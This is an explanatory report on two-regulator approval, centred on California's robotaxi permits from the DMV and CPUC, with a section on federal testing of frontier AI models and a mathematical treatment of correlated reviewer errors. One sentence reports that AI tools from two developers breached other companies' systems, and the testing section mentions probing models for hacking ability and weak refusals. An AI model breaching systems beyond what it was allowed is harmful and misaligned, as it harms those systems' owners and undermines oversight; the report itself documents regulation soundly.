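# Two-regulator approval of AI: one body certifies safety, another permits commercial use

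## What two-regulator approval means

Two-regulator approval, or dual-key authorization, means that a company may sell a product only after two separate public bodies approve it. The technical regulator judges whether the product operates safely. The commercial regulator decides whether the company may offer the product to customers, to which ones, and on what terms. Airlines, banks and nuclear power stations have worked under versions of this arrangement for years. California now applies it to self-driving taxis, the clearest working case involving AI.

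A driverless car in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it may use public roads. Its operator needs a further permission, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), before it may collect fares. The two can arrive far apart. On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, to deploy driverless cars in additional parts of Northern and Southern California. Waymo applied to the commission on 28 January 2026 and received its approval on 14 August, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). So for almost nine months a Waymo car could lawfully drive itself through the new areas but could not lawfully charge anyone for the ride. (A little over two of those months passed before Waymo asked.)

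The California DMV's permit is an example of a safety approval, and the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) is a commercial permit. The commercial regulator can also require a permit for free rides. During Waymo's pilot stage, the CPUC allowed members of the public to ride in driverless test cars but forbade Waymo to charge them (*CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program*, undated). Waymo still needed the commission's permit for these rides, which the commission described as "separate and distinct" from the DMV's.

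### Where "dual key" comes from

The phrase "dual key" comes from nuclear weapons. Under a February 1958 agreement, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain, where Royal Air Force crews operated them and American officers kept custody of the warheads. Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that the British officer's key started the launch sequence and the American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government held a physical veto. The phrase was still in use in 1983, when Lord Kennet asked in Parliament what the "dual key system" for Thor had cost and what an equivalent for cruise missiles would cost (Hansard, 1983).

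People often confuse this safeguard with the two-man rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* reproduces the US Air Force's statement of that rule's purpose, which is to make sure that "a lone individual" cannot carry out an unauthorized act on a nuclear weapon. Both people serve the same force under the same orders, and the second guards against the first one's error or madness. The Thor keys, by contrast, belonged to two governments that might sincerely disagree about whether to fire. Two regulators with different missions are closer to the Thor case.

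In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Until engineers fixed the fault, one person could arm a missile that was supposed to require two keys. Another officer later told Twigge and Scott that devising ways around the dual-key control was "a game we all played".

The analogy has an important limit, because a missile that stays in its shelter harms nobody, whereas a regulator who withholds a permit from a good product deprives people of something useful. Regulators can therefore err either by approving an unsafe system (a false approval) or by refusing a safe one (a false refusal).

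### Four structures that look alike

Many industries answer to more than one agency without needing two approvals. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) classify the ways the US Congress divides authority among agencies. One of their categories is "delegations requiring concurrence", where every agency involved must agree before an activity can go ahead. Two-regulator approval belongs in this category, which contains two distinct arrangements. People often conflate these with two others that fall outside it.

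- Two approvals in sequence, where the second requires the first. A California robotaxi company must hold the DMV's permit before the CPUC will let it sell driverless rides.
- Two independent approvals of the same application. A power line across federal land may need the consent of several regulators and land managers, each deciding under its own legal authority.
- Overlapping regulators with no approval power. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, and a company needs no licence from either to do business.
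- A choice between rival regulators. Before 2010 an American bank could pick its main federal supervisor by picking the kind of charter it held.

The value of a second regulator depends on how the two divide authority. Where both must approve, an unsafe product reaches customers only if it gets past both. Where both enforce the same rules, the overlap may double the chance that somebody notices a violation, but the product is already on sale by then. Where a company can choose its regulator, it has to satisfy only the more lenient one. Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, reports that American legislators and financial experts, looking back at the 2008 crash, blamed the old system of bank supervision for a race to the bottom among the supervisors. That is a serious objection to letting companies choose, but a much weaker one to requiring approval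 from both bodies.

Regulatory arbitrage, Glicksman's subject, means arranging or labelling an activity so that it needs the easier approval, or none. A company that faces two compulsory approvals cannot choose the easier one, but it may still be able to describe its product so that one of them doesn't apply.

### Two questions, and the line between them

The technical regulator decides whether a system is safe to operate, and the commercial regulator decides whether the company may sell it, to whom, and on what terms. The table shows who makes each decision in five working regimes.

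| Regime | Is it safe to operate? | May the company sell it, and on what terms? |
|---|---|---|
| California robotaxis | Department of Motor Vehicles | California Public Utilities Commission |
| US airlines | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Office of the Secretary, Department of Transportation |
| US medical devices | Food and Drug Administration | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (decides whether Medicare pays) |
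| UK banks | Prudential Regulation Authority (financial soundness) | Financial Conduct Authority (treatment of customers and markets) |
| US nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | State utility commissions (in many states, whether customers bear the cost) |

Some rows fit the definition loosely. For example, a device maker is allowed to sell a product even if Medicare has not agreed to pay for it, though for many products the market would then be small.

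The airline row closely fits the two-regulator pattern. Anyone who wants to run an American airline needs "two separate authorizations", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers*. The FAA grants safety authority through an air carrier certificate and a set of operations specifications. The Office of the Secretary grants economic authority if it finds the applicant "fit, willing, and able", based on the managers' experience, the company's finances and compliance record, and whether US citizens own and control it. Economic authority takes effect only when the FAA has issued its certificate, according to the FAA's *Evidence of Economic Authority Request* (2022). Until then, the applicant generally may not take payment or issue tickets, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *US Air Carrier Commuter Rules*. This rule has the same effect as the ban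 on robotaxi fares. However, the FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so both approvals come from the same department.

The safety and commercial questions overlap in practice, because the terms on which a company sells a service affect how dangerous it is, and some of what customers need protection from is physical harm. The Department of Transportation's fitness review is nominally economic, but it covers any history of safety violations. The CPUC requires a robotaxi company to file a passenger safety plan that explains, among other things, how it will deal with hostile people outside the car and, if it offers shared rides, with harassment inside it. The commercial regulator handles these safety questions because they arise only when a company carries the public.

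Waymo's 2026 application shows that the two regulators' responsibilities can be hard to separate. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars could block streets or trolley tracks, and cited a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission rejected the objection, partly because they were reviewing only the passenger safety plan, and the DMV was responsible for the car's safe operation on the road. Yet on 1 May the same staff had asked Waymo for more information on how it would keep riders safe during "operational disruptions", and Waymo's answer also covered the safety of the wider public. If a car stalls on a trolley track with a passenger inside, the commission is responsible for the passenger's safety and the DMV for the car's behaviour on the road, though both are part of the same event. There is a regulatory gap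 if a harm falls within neither body's remit, or if each body thinks it falls within the other's.

Aviation had a longer dispute over the same boundary. SkyWest Charter, an affiliate of the regional carrier SkyWest Airlines, held an FAA certificate for charter and air-taxi work, and the air-taxi rules limited it to fewer than five flights a week on any route. In 2022 it asked the Department of Transportation for authority to fly 30-seat jets without that limit. Unions raised safety objections to this seemingly commercial request. They argued that such frequent flights were effectively scheduled airline service and should meet the stricter rules for scheduled airlines. FlightGlobal reported that captains at scheduled airlines need 1,500 hours of flight time, while charter operators can employ captains with 1,200 and face no minimum for first officers.

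The pilots' union accused the department of avoiding its legal duty to consider safety by deferring to the FAA. The U.S. Department of Transportation approved the application in its *Final Order* (2025). It wrote that it relied on the FAA's technical expertise, that the FAA knew of no reason to act against the company, and that no objector had produced data showing such flights to be unsafe. It called the broader issue important "but outside the scope of this proceeding". It did ask SkyWest Charter to report after a year on the extra precautions the company had volunteered, including putting two fully qualified captains in each cockpit. In Aviation Week's *Point Of Law* (2025), aviation lawyer Kent Jackson described the case as a proxy for a wider industry dispute about charter rules, and read the order as the department refusing to take up matters beyond its remit.

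The department had a good argument, because the FAA writes the rules on pilots and an economic regulator that second-guessed them case by case would make the split pointless. But the unions' case for stricter rules rested on the number of flights, which the department was about to change. By lifting the limit, the department also decided, for the time being, which safety standard would protect a larger number of passengers. The division of labour exists so that each body can rely on the other's expertise. That reliance becomes blame-shifting when a body cites the other's approval or remit to explain why it did not act, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

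### Frontier models and the body that tests them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and help plan an experiment, so its developer cannot list every use in advance the way an airline can list its routes.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the development of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. A government could require a licence at any of them. Smith warns that rules confined to deployment would miss earlier dangers, such as a rival state stealing a model from a badly secured data centre. A commercial permit would also not cover internal use, where a developer runs a model inside its own company without selling access to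 it. Unlike a taxi company, which earns nothing from a car it may not charge for, an AI developer can benefit from an unsold model by using it for its own software and research.

Pre-release evaluation is testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer offers it to users. Testers might check whether the model can break into computer networks, or how easily a user can get it to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work for the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 to signal a shift away from safety and toward growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

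CAISI tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and have since been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' underlying capabilities.

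CAISI does the work of a technical regulator without the power to approve or block a model. It can evaluate a model and report its findings to the developer and the rest of the government, but its agreements don't let it grant or withhold safety approval. The newer federal testing is voluntary too. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published the framework more than a month later. One proposal would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory but still leave it unable to block a release, according to the Institute for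 Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Commercial use gets even less oversight than safety, since no American agency routinely decides whether a developer may sell access to a frontier model, or to whom. A government that wanted two-regulator approval for frontier AI would have to give a testing body the power to refuse certification and find or create a second body to control sales.

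## How two California agencies approve robotaxis

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California applies first to the DMV. A 2012 state law allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads, and section 38750 of the Vehicle Code puts the DMV in charge of these cars. The DMV's first rules, issued in 2014, covered only cars with a test driver at the wheel. Its rules for cars with no driver took effect in April 2018. In May 2018, the CPUC set up its first programmes for carrying passengers in self-driving cars.

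### The DMV's permit

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means putting the cars into public use. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that 36 companies had permits to test with a driver. Six had received permits to test without one, and three had received permits to deploy driverless cars. One of the three, Cruise, later lost its permit. Since 2018, the DMV has allowed only companies with a deployment permit to charge passengers.

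An applicant has to state its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, including the geographic area, types of road, range of speeds, weather and time of day. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the filing that began its latest request to the CPUC, Waymo's domain covers all types of road, including freeways, as well as all speed limits, all hours, and rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The geographic area is therefore the main limit, and Waymo needs the DMV's approval each time it wants to enlarge it.

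The manufacturer must also certify that its cars can obey traffic laws. The cars must meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks, and the manufacturer must give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The DMV issues the permit if the application is complete and the department is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". That standard sets no maximum crash rate and does not compare the cars with human drivers, so the DMV has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

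Since April 2026 the DMV has also asked for a description of the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to operate. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each manufacturer must set out the standards and methods it used. The manufacturer must also explain how its evidence supports the argument, but it does not have to submit all of that evidence, which the DMV thought might be very technical and long. A December 2025 draft let the DMV consult outside experts on these submissions, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. Without such help, a department that mostly licenses drivers and registers cars might struggle to challenge a manufacturer's account of its own software.

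### The CPUC's permit and the Passenger Safety Plan

The CPUC's authority over paid rides long predates robotaxis. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft ruling by one of the five commissioners, traces it to the state constitution and the Public Utilities Code. Together these let the commission regulate every "charter-party carrier", roughly anyone who carries people by motor vehicle for pay. A robotaxi company therefore needs the same kind of permit as a limousine firm.

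Some of that permit's rules don't suit robotaxis. Charter carriers must have their vehicles inspected against a 19-point list written for cars with human drivers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to ask for an exemption because its cars have no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors or speedometer.

The CPUC runs four programmes for self-driving cars. Two are pilots, in which rides must be free, and two are deployment programmes, in which companies may charge fares. Each type has one programme with a safety driver in the car and one without. Waymo entered its first pilot in July 2019 and won permission for paid driverless rides four years later, in August 2023.

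For paid driverless service, a company must hold the charter permit and the DMV's deployment permit, and it must insure the cars. New entrants also submit a 30-day attestation, which the CPUC introduced so that a fleet would gain experience on California roads before it carried passengers. The main document is the Passenger Safety Plan. The California Public Utilities Commission requires the plan to explain how the company will:

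- minimize the risks to passengers of riding in a car with no driver;
- minimize the risks of shared rides, including assault and harassment (only if the company wants to offer them);
- respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, such as a hostile person;
- teach passengers about the technology, the ride and the safety procedures;
- make sure customers can identify the right car and get in and out safely;
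- let passengers contact the company during the ride and get a prompt, complete answer;
- collect, answer and keep passengers' comments and complaints;
- make all of these measures work for passengers with disabilities, including limited mobility or impaired vision.

A human taxi driver does most of these jobs without a written plan. Waymo's January 2026 version describes how riders can sound the horn to find their car and use a prompt on the in-car screen to report an urgent problem. If a car can't complete a trip, support staff can send a replacement.

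### Advice letters

A company applies to the CPUC by sending an advice letter, a procedure modelled on the commission's rules for filings by utilities. The first application for paid driverless service is a "Tier 3" letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on in public. If the company later plans a change to its operations that materially affects its safety plan, such as entering new cities, it files a "Tier 2" letter, which staff can approve themselves.

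The commission lets staff handle these requests because it considers the important decisions already made. Under its rules, staff need only determine "as a technical matter" whether a request falls within what the law or the commission has already authorized. In Waymo's latest case, staff checked whether the revised plan met the requirements the commission had set in 2020 and found it complete.

Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. A protester can argue that the company gave improper notice, that the request would break the law or a commission order, or that the filing contains material errors or omissions. A protester can also argue that the same matter is before the commission in a formal proceeding, that it needs a formal hearing, or that the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. Protesters may not raise policy objections to something the commission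 has already authorized. Staff also relied on this rule when they rejected protests from the San Diego transit agency and its taxicab committee, and they directed both to the commission's rulemaking on self-driving cars.

The restriction has a reasonable purpose. If every new city reopened the question of whether California should have robotaxis at all, a permit would give a company little certainty, and staff would be deciding policy that belongs to the commissioners. But a rulemaking can take years, and a company can expand under the old rules in the meantime. Staff referred San Diego's objectors to a rulemaking that had been running for almost a year when Waymo won approval for the city.

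Objectors can still ask the commissioners to review a staff decision. Several did so after staff approved Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles on 1 March 2024. The commissioners upheld the approval on 20 June.

### How long Waymo waited

Waymo filed its first application for paid driverless service on 12 December 2022, and the commissioners approved it 241 days later, on 10 August 2023. One commissioner voted no and another was absent, according to SFist's *State Commission Votes to Approve Autonomous Taxi Expansion in San Francisco* (2023). Staff have since approved three expansions.

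| Main areas added | DMV approval | Waymo files with CPUC | CPUC staff approval | Days between approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| Sacramento, San Diego, more of the Bay Area and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

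These dates come from the CPUC's approval letter of August 2026. Waymo dates the 2025 approval to 1 May, which would shorten the middle interval to 45 days. None of the figures includes the DMV's review time.

Waymo caused part of the longest wait. It took 68 days to file after the DMV's approval, though it had filed within nine days on the two earlier occasions. It spent another 14 days answering questions from staff. The commission had the application for the remaining 184 days.

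The protest period closed on 17 February, and Waymo replied to the protests a week later. The California Public Utilities Commission records no further step until 1 May, when staff asked for more information. Waymo answered on 15 May, and staff opened a shortened comment period that ended on 28 May and drew no protests. The approval came 78 days later. The letter gives no reason for either of the long gaps.

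The staff asked how Waymo keeps children from riding alone. Waymo described how it checks customers' ages when they open an account, detects a child in the car and intervenes, and acts against customers who break the rules. The staff also asked about rider safety during disruptions such as the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly.

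Staff concluded that the answers were "responsive" to their request, which is a weaker finding than that the procedures would work. Staff did not yet have a settled standard to apply for children travelling alone, because the commission was still working out its requirements in the separate rulemaking.

The application was more complicated than the previous two because it covered much more territory and added a new vehicle, the Ojai. Staff also commonly suspend advice letters to give themselves more time for review, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. But opposition was light, with two protests against 29 letters of support, and staff still took 198 days to review a change they were supposed to check as a technical matter. That was not much less than the 241 days for the original application.

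Riders probably lost less than 266 days of service. Waymo's existing operations continued throughout. After the approval, the company said it would expand gradually and prepare San Diego first, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026).

### The DMV's 2026 rules

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted its biggest revision of the rules since 2018. It had published a first draft in August 2024 and then held three rounds of formal comment.

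The most useful change may be to the DMV's enforcement powers. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and a regulator whose only penalty is to shut a company down will hesitate to use it over a moderate problem. When the DMV wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023, it had to get the company to agree. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, keep to a smaller area, avoid certain roads or weather, shorten its hours, or put a person back in the vehicle. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways after the company's cars entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

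The DMV also stopped requiring annual reports of disengagements, which count the times the self-driving system switched off or the test driver took over. It dropped these reports because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report system failures that make a test driver take over, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. For each stop, they must report how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time.

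Before 2026, the DMV, which judges whether robotaxis drive safely, had fewer reporting rules for cars in public service than for cars still in testing. Companies with a deployment permit did not have to give it crash or disengagement reports, although they sent in crash data anyway. According to the California State Assembly, the department learned about stalled cars from social media and the news.

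Other changes affect how a company earns its permit and runs its fleet:

- An ordinary car must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before the company can move to driverless testing or deployment. The old rules had no such steps.
- Police may issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.
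- From 1 July 2026, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.
- The staff who advise or drive the cars remotely must hold a driving licence. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so they can work from abroad.

The notices of noncompliance look weak so far. The rules set no specific penalty for them, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to report its own violations.

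The revision also allowed driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, which the DMV had previously banned. Before deploying a heavy vehicle, a manufacturer must test it for 500,000 miles with a driver and then another 500,000 without one. A truck that carries only freight needs no passenger permit from the CPUC, so the safety plan and the advice letters do not apply to it.

### The CPUC's rulemaking

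The CPUC is revising its own rules in proceeding R.25-08-013, which it opened on 28 August 2025 to take over unresolved issues from an older proceeding (CPUC, 2025). Baker published a draft of a first decision on 4 September 2026. The draft deals mainly with how the programme is run, and several parts concern the connection between the two regulators.

If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the CPUC's permission lapses automatically. The rules for resuming service are much less clear. Under its 2018 decision, the commission must determine for itself whether a company in the pilot programmes can safely resume. Its 2020 decision says only that a CPUC deployment permit stays suspended until the DMV has restored its own permit.

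Under the draft, the company would send CPUC staff proof that the DMV had reinstated it and evidence that it had fixed the original problem. Staff could then restore the permission or refer a difficult case to the commissioners. Waymo wanted staff to handle reinstatements in all the programmes. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to handle them only for pilots with a safety driver, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading anyone.

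The draft would also make more companies' operational design domains public. Tesla objected that these can contain trade secrets, and other companies said the DMV already had the information. Cities and airports wanted it made public. The draft mostly adopts their position, but limits disclosure to basics such as the map, hours, road types and speeds.

The draft is more favorable to the companies on testing. Los Angeles's transport department had asked for a new 30-day attestation whenever a company added a new type of road, such as freeways. Waymo replied that the requirement existed to give newcomers some road experience, and the draft adopts this view.

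Robotaxis need a third approval to serve an airport, because the airport can keep them off its property even if both state agencies have approved them. The draft would let companies in the driverless pilot serve airports for the first time. Each company would need the airport's written permission, a DMV-approved domain that includes the airport, and a safety plan that addresses the airport's particular risks. Service could begin only after CPUC staff confirmed in writing that they had received all three.

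The draft had no legal force until the commissioners voted on it, and they could take it up on 8 October at the earliest. On 30 October the commission was still adopting the new rules, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Drivers and local officials had rallied outside its meeting the day before to demand more local control. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported that San Diego officials repeated the demand in November.

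*California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reported on 8 December that the commission had voted 5–0 to allow airport service and had dropped its own approval step. If this account, from a consumer technology site, is correct, the commissioners chose a looser rule than the September draft. The requirements for children travelling alone will come in a later decision.

### Nevada's approach

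Six days after California approved Waymo's expansion, Nevada approved three robotaxi companies in a different way. On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority voted unanimously to let Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, but limited the size of each fleet for the first 12 months. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars, and the other two up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The announcement gives no reason for Tesla's higher limit.

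The CPUC's approval of Waymo named the areas and the vehicle but set no limit on the number of cars. California's DMV can now reduce the size of a fleet, but it does so as a penalty after something has gone wrong. Nevada's caps apply from the first day and limit how many people a mistaken approval can expose to harm while the authority learns how the cars perform, though they don't show whether the cars are safe. A cap of 5,000 may not restrict a new service much.

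The Nevada authority also approves the operational design domain and the paid service together, while California divides this work between two agencies. Before a company can start, it must provide inspection documents, have insurance and file its fares. It must return to the same authority if it later wants to enlarge its area. To pick up passengers at the Las Vegas airport, it also needs permission from the county's aviation department.

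## What a second approval does to the rate of mistakes

A second approval lets fewer unsafe products through and blocks more safe ones. The size of each effect depends on how often the two bodies make mistakes and how often they make the same ones.

The basic theory comes from an economics paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which compares two ways of organizing the same people, who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one person accepts it and passes it to a second, who also accepts it. In a polyarchy, people decide separately, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

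Two-regulator approval is a hierarchy in this sense, even if neither regulator outranks the other. The American banks that could choose their supervisor before 2010 operated under something closer to a polyarchy.

### The basic arithmetic

Let p be a body's false approval rate, the share of unsafe systems it passes, and let q be its false refusal rate, the share of safe systems it refuses. Suppose two bodies ask the same question, and both rates are 10% for each. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely.

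An unsafe system then reaches customers only if both bodies wrongly pass it, which happens p × p, or 1%, of the time. A safe system also needs both approvals, and it gets them 90% × 90%, or 81%, of the time, so the two bodies together wrongly refuse 19% of safe systems. In general, the rate of false approvals falls to p² and the rate of false refusals rises to 1 − (1 − q)².

| Arrangement (independent errors) | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
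|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two bodies, either may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Three bodies, any two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The last row describes a committee, the subject of Sah and Stiglitz's follow-up paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). A majority rule reduces both kinds of error, while a double veto reduces one and increases the other. But a majority rule needs three full reviews, and a government would have to let companies sell products that one of its own safety bodies had refused.

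The percentages also don't show how many systems each error affects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are for unsafe systems. One body would approve 5 of the unsafe systems and refuse 95 of the safe ones. Two independent bodies would approve an average of 0.5 unsafe systems and refuse about 180 safe ones. The second body therefore blocks 19 additional safe systems for every unsafe one it stops. That could be well justified for airliners but not for a product whose worst failure would only require a refund.

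If a company can fix its application and try again, a false refusal mainly causes delay. But retrying also gives unsafe systems another chance. If errors on the second attempt were independent of those on the first, allowing one retry would roughly double false approvals, from 1% to 2%.

Adding a second independent regulator can reduce false approvals while refusing fewer safe systems than making one regulator stricter, because a second review adds information and a higher pass mark does not. Suppose a regulator scores each system for safety, and the scores of safe and unsafe systems follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. To cut its false approvals from 10% to 1% by raising the pass mark, the regulator would have to refuse about 41% of safe systems. Two independent regulators would reach the same 1% while refusing 19%.

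### When both bodies make the same mistake

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Two regulators may hire people with similar training and read the same evidence, so they will tend to misjudge the same systems.

The correlation ρ measures how closely the two bodies' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the bodies always make the same mistakes. If each body has a chance p of passing an unsafe system, the chance that both pass it is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the chance that both would err if their errors were independent, and the second is what shared causes of error add.

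If the two bodies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the false approval rate is 1% + (0.5 × 10% × 90%), or 5.5%. The second body still removes almost half of the false approvals, but it would remove nine-tenths if the errors were independent. False refusals fall from 19% to 14.5%, since the two bodies also wrongly refuse many of the same safe systems. With a correlation of 1, both rates return to 10%, and the second review adds only time and expense.

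Engineers have learned how easily they can overestimate the independence of backups. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems and the regulators who assess them, describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged every engine, and the engines restarted after it left the cloud. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big for it to handle. An identical backup took over and shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

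The usual remedy is to build the backup differently, for instance by giving the work to separate teams. Downer reports that experiments found such backups safer than identical ones, but less safe than truly independent ones would be. Engineers with similar training often arrive at similar designs, and different designs still have to cope with the same storm. Using different inputs can help more. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning, so a fault in one source need not affect the others.

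By that logic, separating the two regulators achieves little if both rely on the developer's own tests. If the second body collected its own evidence, such as reports from police or customers, its errors would probably be more independent of the first body's, even if its staff were less expert.

### When the second body does not examine safety

Now suppose the second body checks only commercial matters, such as insurance and fares, and refuses 10% of safe systems on those grounds. False refusals rise to 19%, just as before. False approvals stay at 10% if all the unsafe systems meet the commercial requirements. If the second body refuses safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, false approvals drop to 9%, as they would if it rejected one applicant in ten at random. In the example of 1,000 applications, it would then block 171 additional safe systems for each unsafe one it stopped.

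Some of these refusals may be justified for other reasons, since a safe robotaxi with no insurance should probably not carry passengers. But they are not a second safety check. When the CPUC approved Waymo's latest expansion, for example, it declined to reassess the company's driving.

### When each body relies on the other

The calculations so far treat each body's error rate as fixed, but people may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking. Suppose one careful body misses 10% of unsafe systems. If errors are independent, two less careful bodies together miss more than that only when each misses more than about 32% (the square root of 0.10), which is over three times the careful body's rate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 17%.

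The order of review also matters. If the first body stays careful and only the second relaxes, two bodies cannot let through more unsafe systems than one would, because the first still stops 90% of them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known warning about this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways backups go wrong.

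The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's remark that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Adding a component can also introduce such a fault. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing, and one failure in ten causes an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. One regulator's mistake seldom disables the other's review so directly. The closest equivalent is a mistaken approval that the other body accepts as proof of safety.

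Sagan called the second problem social shirking. Unlike spare pumps, guards and officials know about their colleagues and may leave work to them. The design researcher Don Norman offers a possible example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, though a small team might have missed it too.

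The third problem is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a safeguard exists. Sagan's main example is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold impaired both. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults.

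For a regulated product, overcompensation might mean that a developer does less of its own testing because two agencies will review the product, and so submits more unsafe applications. With a correlation of 0.5, a rise of about 82% in unsafe applications would cancel the benefit of the second approval.

Sagan showed that these effects could defeat a backup, but did not measure how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong the effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn kept the rest of the model but had each new guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then becomes much more effective than it ever does in Sagan's model, and it never collapses.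 Bunn added that extra guards might also make each one braver, or allow a two-man rule.

Even in Sagan's harsher version, adding a second guard helps. One guard stops 75% of attacks, while two guards who are each 60% effective and fail independently stop 84%. The share of attacks stopped begins to fall with the third guard. So the model is a stronger argument against adding a third or fourth approval than against adding a second.

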